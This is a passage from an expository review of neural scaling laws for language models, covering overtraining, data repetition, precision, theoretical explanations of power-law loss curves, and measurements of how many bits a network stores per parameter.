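One possible explanation is that a small model runs out of room, so the better it fits its pretraining text, the more it must give up to learn anything else. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) consider this in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* but find that the learning rate also matters. They fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters each at several learning rates and compared them at the same fine-tuning loss. A lower rate preserved more of the older skills. If limited room were the only cause, models of the same size that had learned the new examples equally well should have forgotten about the same amount.

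Rofin and colleagues blame the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining, which lets the parameters settle into a narrower valley of the loss, where a small change does more harm. SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, kept a constant learning rate for most of its pretraining, and its sensitivity to noise hardly changed during that time. Both sensitivity and forgetting jumped when the rate began to fall. The group acknowledges that this evidence is correlational. The falling rate also can't fully explain the fragility, because Springer and colleagues' small models all ended at a rate of zero and still became more fragile with more text.

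In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested a constant learning rate as a remedy for fragility after long training. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters this way and compared them with models whose learning rate decayed on standard schedules. The larger constant-rate model had a pretraining loss 0.127 nats higher than the best of the others, but after fine-tuning it scored 1.1 points higher on average. The smaller model gained only 0.3 points. The advantage also held in runs of 2 trillion tokens. The fragility therefore comes at least partly from the training method, and it gives little reason to think that overtrained models have run out of capacity.

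### More parameters on the same text

The opposite problem arises when developers can afford a larger model but have no new text. They can train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters to find out how much this helps. The largest was trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

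To describe longer repetition, they replaced D in the additive formula with an effective amount of data,

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and R* a constant of about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the distinct text, 16 passes about 10.5 times, and unlimited passes 16 times. The formula treats parameters in the same way. Beyond the compute-optimal number for the distinct text, each additional parameter counts for less, and parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore recommended increasing the number of passes slightly faster than model size. They checked this with 25 billion distinct tokens, where a model with 27% fewer parameters and more passes did better than the one that the original formula recommended.

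With only 100 million distinct tokens, the compute-optimal model for a single pass has about 7 million parameters. The lowest loss came from models with roughly 20 to 60 times as many parameters and a similar increase in passes. Past that range, the loss rose again. Model size can thus grow a long way without new text, but this takes a huge amount of computation and eventually stops helping. The effective-data formula can't represent the rise in loss, but Bryant and Liu's overfitting term can.

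Newer measurements put the value of repetition lower. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* compared repeated training directly with fresh text, using models with 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. Over more passes the average value fell, and it reached half after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D includes repeats. That is between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. At 5.3 passes, a half-value average makes the text worth about 3.2 times its length. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives 4.7.

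The paper also estimated the best model for a fixed stock of text. For 500 million distinct tokens, the lowest predicted loss was at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes through the text. With a single pass, the best size would have been about 20 million parameters, so repetition allowed the model to grow about eightfold. Within the range of sizes and passes tested, using more computation beyond that point raised the loss. Repeating each portion of text several times in a row, instead of going through the whole collection again, also raised the loss, by as much as 0.46 bits per byte.

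These limits depend on the training method. None of the models in that study used weight decay, which guards against overfitting by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, showed how much difference it makes. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. With the usual weight decay of 0.1 and the best number of passes over the data for each model size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Their best loss with this method was 3.75 nats.

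They then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes. The large models needed a weight decay about 30 times the usual value. Now the loss kept falling as the models grew, up to 1.4 billion parameters, or seven parameters for every token. It followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions. Overfitting had disappeared, but a limit remained. At 1.4 billion parameters the last term is already less than 0.04 nats, so an infinitely large model would hardly do better. The 3.43 nats are a floor set by the data, just as the size floor is set by the number of parameters.

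Kim and colleagues lowered that floor by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the 3.43 nats predicted for a single model of unlimited size. The researchers estimated that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.17. The usual method, which already repeats its text, would need 5.17 times as much text to match that, though this figure relies on several layers of extrapolation. The best group they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the usual method would achieve with 3.75 times as much text.

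A small model kept most of the benefit. The group used eight models with 300 million parameters each to generate new text, then trained a single model of the same size on both this text and the original. Its loss was 3.36 nats, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone. So the model trained only on the original text had enough parameters to do better, but had learned less from that text than it could have.

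The data saving was even bigger in a test on a larger model. Kim and colleagues continued the training of Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text, using 4 billion of the 73 billion tokens available. Eight such models combined averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on all 73 billion tokens with another group's settings averaged 39.2%. Part of the gain came from a smaller batch size, which by itself raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

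The group trained models from scratch on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict that the fivefold saving would persist with more. If it does, it would only postpone the need for new text. They cite estimates that pretraining computation grows about fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by 3%. Under the square-root rule, four times the computation requires twice the text, so a one-time fivefold saving would cover about two and a half years of growth.

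## Why is more data not enough for a fixed set of parameters?

Training data determine which settings of a network's parameters work best, and more data determine them more precisely. The simplest explanation of a size floor is that data do nothing else. Suppose a model has k parameters and learns from n independent examples. Its best settings are those with the lowest loss on unlimited data, and a finite sample leads to slightly different ones. Around the best settings the loss forms a bowl, so an error of δ in one parameter costs hδ²/2 nats, where h is the curvature of the bowl in that direction. The chance composition of the sample produces errors whose average square is about 1/(nh), because the examples fix a parameter more precisely where the bowl is steep. The curvature cancels, each parameter costs 1/(2n), and the expected excess loss is about

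k/(2n) nats.

A loaded die has five free probabilities, since the six must add up to 1. Someone who estimates them from 100 throws will predict further throws with an excess loss of about 0.025 nats per throw, compared with someone who knows the true probabilities. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, derive the same 1/n decline for any set of probabilities estimated by counting. The rule assumes that examples far outnumber parameters, that the loss curves upward in every direction around its minimum, and that the best parameter settings come close to the true probabilities. If the last assumption fails, the constant changes but the excess loss still shrinks as 1/n.

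This account produces a floor, because the excess loss is measured from the best function the model can express, and the model stops improving once it has found that function. But the account fits language models' losses badly. For 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, k/(2n) is 0.025 nats, while the data term in Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted formula is 0.356, or 14 times as much. At 2 trillion tokens the two figures are 0.00025 and 0.066, a ratio of about 260. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so n should be smaller than the token count, but reducing n by a constant factor can't correct a ratio that grows with the amount of data.

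The rule also doesn't explain why larger networks do better. On a fixed dataset, extra parameters increase k/(2n). A larger network has a lower loss only if the loss of the best function it can express falls by more than this increase, and the rule doesn't predict how fast that loss falls with size.

### Variance and resolution

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) makes the contrast exact: it distinguishes cases by which resource is scarce and which is growing. The table shows how the loss approaches its limit in each case.

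| | Network small for its data | Network large for its data |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 1/D | 1/D^α, with α set by the data |
| Larger network | 1/N^α, with α set by the data | 1/width |

They call the cases with an exponent of 1 variance-limited. When data far outnumber parameters, the training loss at any given parameter values differs from the loss on unlimited data only by chance, with a variance proportional to 1/D. If the outcome of training depends smoothly on the training loss, the trained network approaches its unlimited-data limit at the same rate. This rate matches the k/(2n) result, but the argument doesn't give the constant. In the other two cases, which are resolution-limited, the scarce resource is the one that grows. Each addition lets the network capture finer structure in the data, and the exponents are usually below 1.

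As a fixed network receives more data, new examples at first reveal structure that it can still learn. Later examples only reduce errors caused by chance in the training sample, and the loss settles towards a floor. This floor is the lowest loss the network can reach with its fixed set of parameters, so more data cannot change it.

To test the variance-limited cases, Bahri and colleagues trained networks with about 1,000 parameters on much larger datasets, and very wide networks on about 100 examples. The exponents were close to 1 for several network designs, datasets and loss functions. In the resolution-limited case, they varied with the dataset. Merging the 100 categories of a standard image dataset into broader ones left the data exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images of a similar dataset changed it strongly. The data exponent therefore seems to depend more on the inputs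 than on the labels the network is trained to predict.

The slow power laws of language models look resolution-limited. But models with more than 2,000 tokens per parameter still improve slowly, which fits less well, because their excess loss should by then be falling as 1/D. This may be because training on more tokens in a single pass also takes more steps. Bahri and colleagues instead trained their small networks on all the data at every step. They expect the 1/D law to hold for small batches too, but have not proved it.

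### More bits for each parameter

Estimating a parameter more precisely is different from storing it with more bits, but one might expect either to help a network that has run out of parameters. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured the effect of storage precision with 465 language models. Most had 30 million to 220 million parameters and trained on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens. During training, the researchers rounded the parameters, the internal signals, or both to between 3 and 12 bits, and compared the results with ordinary 16-bit training. Precision fitted into the additive formula as a change in the size term, with N replaced by an effective number of parameters

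N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ)),

where P is the number of bits per parameter and γ a fitted constant. A network with fewer bits per parameter can thus match one with more bits if it has enough extra parameters. Rounding the internal signals multiplies N_eff by further factors of the same form.

Adding bits to each parameter soon makes little difference. If γ were 3 bits, a network with 4-bit parameters would count as 74% of its nominal size, one with 8-bit parameters as 93% and one with 16-bit parameters as 99.5%. No number of bits could take it past 100%. When P is well below γ, N_eff is close to NP/γ, so it depends on the total number of bits in the network. When P is well above γ, N_eff depends only on the number of parameters. This second case applies to models with 16-bit parameters, which also fits the small gain in storage capacity that Morris and colleagues found between 16 and 32 bits.

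Later work has kept the idea of an effective size but revised the numbers. *QuEST* (2025) describes a training method that remains stable even with 1-bit parameters and signals, and finds the best trade-off at about 4 bits, slightly ahead of 3. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar saturating formula. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports large deviations from Kumar and colleagues' formula at low precision and proposes a replacement that distinguishes the bits for a number's order of magnitude from those for its digits. It also reports that, at low precision, training beyond some number of tokens makes the loss worse, and that a larger model or higher precision raises that number. These are all fitted formulas. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes the understanding of the subject as mostly empirical and begins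 a theory with linear models.

Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a model's parameters after training raises its loss, by an amount that grows roughly as a power of the number of training tokens per parameter and exponentially as the number of bits falls. In their most overtrained models, extra training data eventually made the loss after rounding worse. They suggest that a model trained on more text stores more information in its parameters, so small changes to them destroy more of it. That would favour the storage interpretation. Springer and colleagues saw a similar loss of robustness to random noise, but later experiments traced part of that fragility to the learning rate.

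### Finer pieces and more features

If precision isn't what a small network lacks, the next thing to explain is why its best function is worse, and why that function improves so slowly with N. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat a network as something that divides its inputs into regions and makes a simple approximation in each. Suppose the correct answer is a smooth function of d variables, each between 0 and 1. Cutting this space into cubes of side s takes

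N = s^(−d)

cubes. With one constant per cube, the error inside a cube is proportional to s and the squared error to s², which is N^(−2/d). Networks built from ReLU units, a common type, can fit a sloping surface in each region instead. The error is then proportional to s², and the squared error to s⁴, or N^(−4/d). The excess cross-entropy behaves in the same way, because for small errors it is also quadratic.

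The exponent is therefore 1 in 4 dimensions but only 0.1 in 40. Halving the side of the cubes in 40 dimensions requires 2^40 (about a trillion) times as many cubes. Unlimited data would determine the best surface for each cube exactly, but the true function would still curve inside the cube, so some error would remain.

Real inputs have far more dimensions than this, but much of the variation may be irrelevant to the task. The theory assumes that a network maps its inputs onto a lower-dimensional surface, the data manifold, and that d is its dimension. To test this, Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring examples' activations in the last layer, and separately measured how the loss fell as the networks grew. The results fitted the prediction d = 4/α well.

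For language models, the measured dimension did not match 4/α. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 gives 4/α of about 53, while the measured dimension was at least 90. This doesn't contradict the theory, which says only that α should be at least 4/d, since a function with simple structure is easier to approximate. But the exponent of 0.076 came from a fit without an irreducible loss. The refitted exponent of 0.35 gives 4/α of about 11, which is much further from the measured dimension. For language, the theory therefore provides a mechanism and a loose bound, but no usable prediction of the exponent.

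*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) starts from features instead of regions. Its artificial data come from a large set of hidden features, a few of which vary a great deal and most of which vary very little. The variation contributed by the i-th strongest feature falls as i^−(1+α). A model with N adjustable weights can capture roughly the N strongest features, and the total variation in the rest is proportional to N^(−α). A dataset of D examples reveals roughly D features, so the loss levels off once either N or D is much smaller than the other.

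In this model, the network can learn about one more feature from each additional example, but it needs one more parameter to represent that feature. With suitable safeguards against overfitting, it is therefore best to keep parameters and examples in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for language. The power law ends when N or D exceeds the number of hidden features, and it does not appear if all features of the data contribute equally.

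Maloney and colleagues solved the model mathematically and confirmed the solution with simulations, but the model is linear and uses fixed random features, while a real network learns its features. Li and Maddison's noisy quadratic formula provides some indirect support. It is based on a similar idea, and it predicted much larger transformer runs better than the additive formula did.

The manifold and spectral accounts are closely related. Bahri and colleagues show that in linear models the dimension of the manifold limits how slowly the spectrum can fall, so a higher-dimensional manifold allows a longer tail of weak features. They also find that, with a power-law spectrum, the loss scales with model size and dataset size by the same exponent.

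### Discrete skills and a worked example

A network's knowledge may also consist of separate pieces. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that predicting text requires many facts and skills, each of which a network either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If each takes up the same number of parameters, a larger network has room for proportionally more.

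The consequences are easiest to work out for plain facts. Let the fact of rank k come up with probability

p_k = k^(−a)/Z,

where a is greater than 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The network answers correctly if it knows the fact and wrongly if it doesn't. Suppose first that data are unlimited and the network holds the K commonest facts. Its error is the total probability of all the others. Replacing the sum by an integral gives

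error from size ≈ K^−(a−1) / ((a−1)Z).

Now suppose that the network is unlimited but has seen only D examples. As a simple approximation, it has learned every fact with a frequency above 1/D, which it should have met at least once. The rarest such fact has k^(−a)/Z = 1/D, so the number of facts revealed is

R = (D/Z)^(1/a).

Putting R in place of K gives

error from data ≈ (D/Z)^−(a−1)/a / ((a−1)Z).

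The error thus falls as K^(−(a−1)) with size and more slowly, as D^(−(a−1)/a), with data. When both are limited, the number of facts the network learns is the smaller of K and R. For the network to learn everything the data reveal, K must grow with R, as D^(1/a).

For a = 1.5, Z is 2.61. The error from size is 0.77/√K, and the error from data is 1.05/D^(1/3). The last column of the table is for a network that can hold 10,000 facts.

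| Examples | Facts revealed | Error, unlimited network | Error, 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5,300 | 1.05% | 1.05% |
| 10 million | 24,000 | 0.49% | 0.77% |
| 100 million | 114,000 | 0.23% | 0.77% |
| 1 billion | 527,000 | 0.11% | 0.77% |

The smaller network stops improving at about 2.6 million examples. Every tenfold increase in data reveals 4.6 times as many facts, so the number of facts the network can hold, K, must grow 4.6-fold to keep up. If each fact takes the same number of parameters to store, the number of parameters must also grow 4.6-fold.

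The sharp cut-off at 1/D is a simplification, because chance affects which of the rarer facts appear in the data. Accounting for chance lowers the error from limited data by about 11% but leaves the exponent unchanged. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives this exponent for a learner that memorizes everything it has seen. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), researchers who studied how people learn debugging, assembly and repair work reached the same formula independently. The formula depends on some facts being more common than others. If all facts were equally common, the error would fall exponentially with the number of examples.

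This describes language models only partly. A size exponent of 0.35 implies a = 1.35, so ten times the data would need about 5.5 times the parameters, which matches the 5 to 6 times that Hestness and colleagues' word models needed. But the same value of a implies a data exponent of 0.26, while the refitted formula has 0.37 and requires parameters to grow about as fast as the data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes the same weakness: the discrete-skill model predicts the size exponent well but usually underestimates the improvement with training steps. The loss curve in the example also flattens more abruptly than real ones, which bend gradually as a network nears its floor.

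Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 parts. In each part, a network had to determine whether three particular digits contained an odd or even number of ones, and some parts came up much more often than others. As the networks grew, they learned each part fairly abruptly, and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law.

They also looked for discrete skills in Pythia, a series of open language models. The loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping at one. To estimate how often a language model uses each skill, they grouped tokens on which the smallest model's loss responded similarly to changes in its parameters. The size of the groups fell with rank as a power of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 implied by the model-size exponent. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the agreement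 is weak evidence. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that allowing for an irreducible loss nearly doubles the model-size exponent. The expected power is then about −1.16.

Michaud and colleagues think discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. They also acknowledge that making a network larger only adds capacity in their model, while larger real networks also learn more from each example.

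The smooth-function and discrete-skill explanations can be compatible. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) models a dataset as randomly connected points, where neighbouring points are connected if the same rule applies to both. With few connections, the points form many separate clusters of very different sizes, which behave like skills, while with many connections, one large cluster dominates and the network has a single function to approximate. At the transition between these two cases, the theory gives a size exponent of about 1, much higher than in language, but Brill leaves open how the theory's "degrees of freedom" translate into parameters.

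*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts the effect of more data more precisely. Distant tokens are only weakly related, so a model needs more text to detect and use the relation. More data therefore lets it draw on a longer stretch of preceding text. The paper measures how quickly these relations weaken with distance and how much a longer context helps prediction. It uses these two rates, without fitting anything to the learning curves, to predict the data exponent for transformers trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles, and the measured curves agree well. But the models were large enough that size did not matter, so the theory does not predict the floor that a fixed number of parameters puts on the loss.

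### Many features in a narrow network

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. A model with 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,000 can't give every token a direction at right angles to all the others. The directions have to overlap, which is called superposition, so a network that reads out one token also picks up a little of the others.

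Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in a small model trained to compress up to 10,240 features into m numbers and then recover them. Under weak superposition, the model represents about the m most common features cleanly and leaves out the rest. The loss is the total frequency of the omitted features. If frequency falls as rank^(−a), the loss is proportional to m^(−(a−1)), as in the example with facts.

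Under strong superposition, the model represents all the features, and the loss comes from their overlaps. When many more than m feature directions share an m-dimensional space, the largest squared overlap can't be less than about 1/m. The loss accordingly fell as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequency distributions, including some that weren't power laws. It fell faster only when frequencies dropped very steeply with rank.

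Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the tokens' directions in the output layer fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). In Hoffmann and colleagues' models, N grows as about m^2.5, so a loss that falls as 1/m falls as N^(−0.40), close to the refitted N^(−0.35).

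That matches language better than the manifold theory did. But wider models are usually deeper too, and the small model has no counterpart to a transformer's intermediate layers, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate. They did not study how the loss depends on the amount of data.

Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) include the data explicitly in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*. Their model predicts each token from the one before it, using fixed random directions of width w for a vocabulary of V tokens. They compare its loss on the training text with that of a model without a width limit. Part of the difference comes from chance irregularities in the training counts and shrinks as the text grows. The rest comes from the limited width and remains however much text is added.

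If token frequencies fall as rank^(−a) with a above 1, the part due to width falls as w^−(a−1). In the two text collections that Enoch and Dohmatob used, a was slightly below 1, at 0.94. For a exactly 1 and a width much smaller than the vocabulary, the remaining share of the initial loss due to width is

1 − log w / log V.

With 50,000 tokens, a width of 224 would remove half of it and a width of 1,000 about 64%. In experiments on subsets of both collections, the measured curves matched the theory closely. The limitation is that the directions are random. A language model learns where to put its tokens, so it may need less width.

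### Power laws without power laws in the data

Many of these accounts derive the power law in the loss from a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data needs a power law by training two-layer transformers on text without one. They connected 8,192 points, each serving as a token, with about 53,000 random links. They then generated sequences by moving from point to point, each time following a link chosen uniformly at random from those at the current point. All tokens appear about equally often, and each has about 13 possible successors.

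The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for size and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve with the same number of constants had an average squared error about 7 times as large for size and 24 times as large for data. The fits for size were less clean, and the results depended on tuning the learning rate carefully. A simple table of counts would give a data exponent of 1, so the transformers learned the links more slowly than counting would.

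This is a serious problem for the ranked-facts model as a general explanation. If all links are equally common, a network with room for half of them should get half of them right, and the error should fall in a straight line as the network grows. Enoch and Dohmatob's formula also gives a straight line for equally common tokens. The manifold theory does not obviously apply, because the points are separate symbols with no smooth surface beneath them. The links also have no power-law spectrum, though Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that one might develop in the network's internal signals during training.

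Strong superposition fits better because it doesn't require unequal frequencies, but its prediction is not a clear match. In these networks, N grows at a rate between w and w², so a loss proportional to 1/w would give a size exponent between 0.5 and 1, which is at or below the measured exponent.

The structure of the data still affects the exponents. When Barkeshli and colleagues generated sequences from the frequencies of token pairs in real text, the size exponent was 0.98. It was 0.55 for text written by a one-layer transformer, and about 0.50 for text written by a two-layer transformer and for real text. Power laws in the data may therefore help determine how fast the loss falls without being the reason it falls as a power law. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) studied artificial languages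 with nested rules and found that making some rules much more common than others did not change the long-run rate at which next-token prediction improves with data.

### Room to store or room to approximate

Only the discrete-skill account directly implies that a small network runs out of storage. Its facts and skills each take up space, and K in the worked example is effectively a storage capacity, though it isn't measured in units of storage. The manifold and spectral accounts describe a shortage of representational capacity. In the manifold account, a network could store every parameter to a thousand decimal places and still have too few regions to approximate the function well. In the spectral account, a linear model with N weights can combine only N features, however precisely it stores the weights.

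It is harder to say whether width is a capacity limit, because the answer depends on how the network represents features. Under weak superposition, a narrow network leaves out rare features, much as it would if its storage were full. Under strong superposition, it represents all the features but loses accuracy because they interfere with each other.

Using more than 16 bits per parameter doesn't help distinguish the storage interpretation from the approximation one. The extra bits don't add regions or directions, and in practice they hardly enlarge the memory either, so both interpretations predict the small effect that researchers observe.

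The random links allow a rougher but more informative check. Naming one of 8,192 points takes 13 bits, so a full list of every point's successors takes about 1.4 million bits. The narrowest transformers that Barkeshli and colleagues trained on sequences from random links have a width of 128 and, by a standard count, about 1.4 million parameters. One bit per parameter could hold the list, yet wider networks reached a lower loss after the same amount of training. A shortage of storage is therefore not the obvious explanation, although a network may need more room than the shortest possible list.

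Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that small networks often fall short because training fails to find good parameter values, even when they exist. A larger network reaches a given loss in fewer steps, perhaps because good values are easier to find with more parameters. They suggest that the power law in N might disappear if each size of network were trained with the best possible method for that size. In that case, part of the apparent limit on how well a network of a given size can do would be due to the training method.

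## How many bits can a network store in each parameter?

To measure storage capacity, researchers train a network on data whose information content they know exactly, then calculate how much the trained network shortens the description of those data. An ideal code describes an outcome of probability p in −log₂ p bits. In the main test by Morris and colleagues, each sequence has 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so describing it without the network takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the trained network gives the whole sequence a probability of one half, describing it takes only one bit, so the network has stored the other 703.

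The data have to be random so that none of the saving can come from learning general patterns. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) gives another reason, which is that a designer could build a fixed dataset into the architecture and need no trainable parameters. Random data also impose a hard limit, because a network with P parameters of b bits each has only 2^(bP) possible settings and so can't save more than bP bits on average.

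### Random strings

Morris and colleagues trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, including embeddings, on random datasets of increasing size. The networks memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The fitted line gives about 3.6 bits per parameter, though individual designs ranged from 2.9 to 3.9.

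As a check, the group fixed the number of sequences at 4,096 and made them longer. When the sequences had 32 tokens, a network with about 670,000 parameters stored all 1.44 million bits in the data. With 64 tokens, it stored 2.3 million of the 2.9 million bits. With 256 tokens, it stored only 2.4 million of the 11.5 million bits.

All such figures are lower bounds, since a better training method might find parameter values that store more. On the largest datasets, training ended before the networks reached their plateau.

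### Facts about invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li measured the storage of facts. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender, which together take 47.6 bits to specify. They then turned these facts into short biographies. Most of the words in a biography are filler, so the count uses only the loss on names and on the six attributes:

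bits stored = N_people · (log₂ N₀ − ℓ_name + log₂ S₀ − ℓ_attributes).

N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and each ℓ is the network's average loss per person in bits. If a network has learned someone's birth year but not the day, the year still counts toward the bits stored. A network that has learned a million people perfectly can't predict which of them the next biography will describe, so its loss on names is log₂ of a million, or 19.9 bits. It has therefore stored 7.3 bits per name. Including the attributes, the total for all million people is about 55 million bits.

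The networks followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had 1 million to 500 million parameters. When training included each fact 1,000 times, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none exceeded 2.3. They learned almost everything as long as the data held no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so learning the facts about the million people takes a network with about 30 million parameters.

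With only 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. One pass through the data can include many exposures to the same fact, because the fact can appear in many wordings. Networks trained on 40 versions of each biography, written by a language model, stored only slightly less per parameter. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the networks could also use the stored facts to answer questions about the other half.

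Architecture mattered little after 1,000 exposures. Two newer designs, LLaMA and Mistral, stored about as much as GPT-2, and so did a version of GPT-2 without feed-forward layers, where researchers usually think transformers store facts. After 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as the newer designs, and Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to a type of feed-forward layer that is harder to train. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used less than a tenth of its parameters for each token, yet an ordinary network stored only 1.3 times as much per total parameter. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applies the same biography test to models that run their layers several times.

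The quality of the rest of the text mattered much more. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the useful biographies with seven times as much junk, which was text about other random people who each appeared too rarely to be learned. After 100 exposures to the useful facts, the networks stored one-twentieth as much about them as networks trained without the junk. Even after 300 exposures, they stored only a third as much as a network that had seen the facts 100 times in clean data. Putting a special marker in front of every useful biography reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. Highly repetitive junk did no harm. The 2-bit figure therefore applies to clean, often-repeated facts, and a network trained on web pages may store rare facts far less efficiently.

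### More parameters or more precise ones

When Morris and colleagues switched from 16-bit to 32-bit training, capacity rose from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, a gain of only 9% for twice the memory. Adding parameters increased capacity much more. One of their networks, with 1.06 million parameters, stored 3.75 million bits in 16-bit training and 4.02 million in 32-bit training. A wider network with 3.7 million parameters, 3.5 times as many, stored 13.0 million bits in 16-bit training, which is also 3.5 times as much.

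In principle, higher precision could replace additional parameters. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that a transformer can memorize a number of facts with roughly the square root of that number of parameters. A million facts would need about 1,000 parameters, but even if each fact carried only one bit, each parameter would have to hold about 1,000 bits. Capacity grows little when precision rises from 16 to 32 bits, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't come close to such solutions. It uses only a few bits of each parameter, so the number of parameters sets the capacity.

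Experiments that round the parameters of a trained network support this. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding each parameter to 8 bits caused no noticeable loss of stored facts, while rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. *Bits and Memories* (2026) reports the same pattern for word-for-word recall of training text. Rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect, but at 4 bits, a model with 410 million parameters lost nearly three quarters of its word-for-word recall and a little under half of its general ability.

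Results from networks trained at low precision from the start are harder to interpret. A parameter with three possible values can hold at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) repeated the biography test with such parameters, and their 50-million-parameter network ended up with only 6% of the capacity of a 16-bit one. But these networks had stored far more earlier in training, then lost most of it while the learning rate was falling through a range that made training unstable. Keeping the rate high until the last tenth of training raised the final storage 4.3-fold. The 6% therefore mostly reflects a training failure rather than how much three-valued parameters can hold.

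### Why other experiments give other figures

Experiments with random data have produced figures from 0.5 to about 5 bits per parameter. *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* reports the highest figure, for recurrent networks that learned random yes-or-no labels for random inputs. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers with only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters to assign random labels to random four-token inputs. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used 100,000 random binary sequences, some of which appeared far more often than others. Basareh and colleagues used random facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object.

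| Study | Bits per parameter | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* | 3–6, about 5 on average | Hundreds to thousands of runs to tune each network |
| Morris and colleagues | about 3.6 | A million training steps, partial recall counts |
| Basareh and colleagues | 2.0–2.2 on larger datasets | Up to 40,000 exposures, every fact must be right |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | about 2 | 1,000 exposures, partial recall counts |
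| Song and Ye | about 0.8 | Dropout and strong weight decay |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.5–1 | Unequal repetition, 90% accuracy counts as stored |

Song and Ye's figure is low at least partly because of how they trained their networks. They were studying grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples first and gets new ones right only much later. They used dropout and strong weight decay, which both work against memorization. They also counted only the labels, since the network is given the inputs. They present the figure as what their networks stored, not as an upper limit. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the common sequences took up far more of the training than they needed, while the rarest got very little.

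Repetition may account for some of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits. Each of Morris and colleagues' runs processed about 2 billion sequences. About 36,000 sequences are enough to fill their network with 6.9 million parameters, so training on a dataset of that size repeated each one more than 50,000 times. But Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures, tuned their training thoroughly and still got just over 2 bits. The rest of the gap probably comes from the kind of data and from Basareh and colleagues' stricter test, in which a single wrong answer disqualifies the whole dataset.

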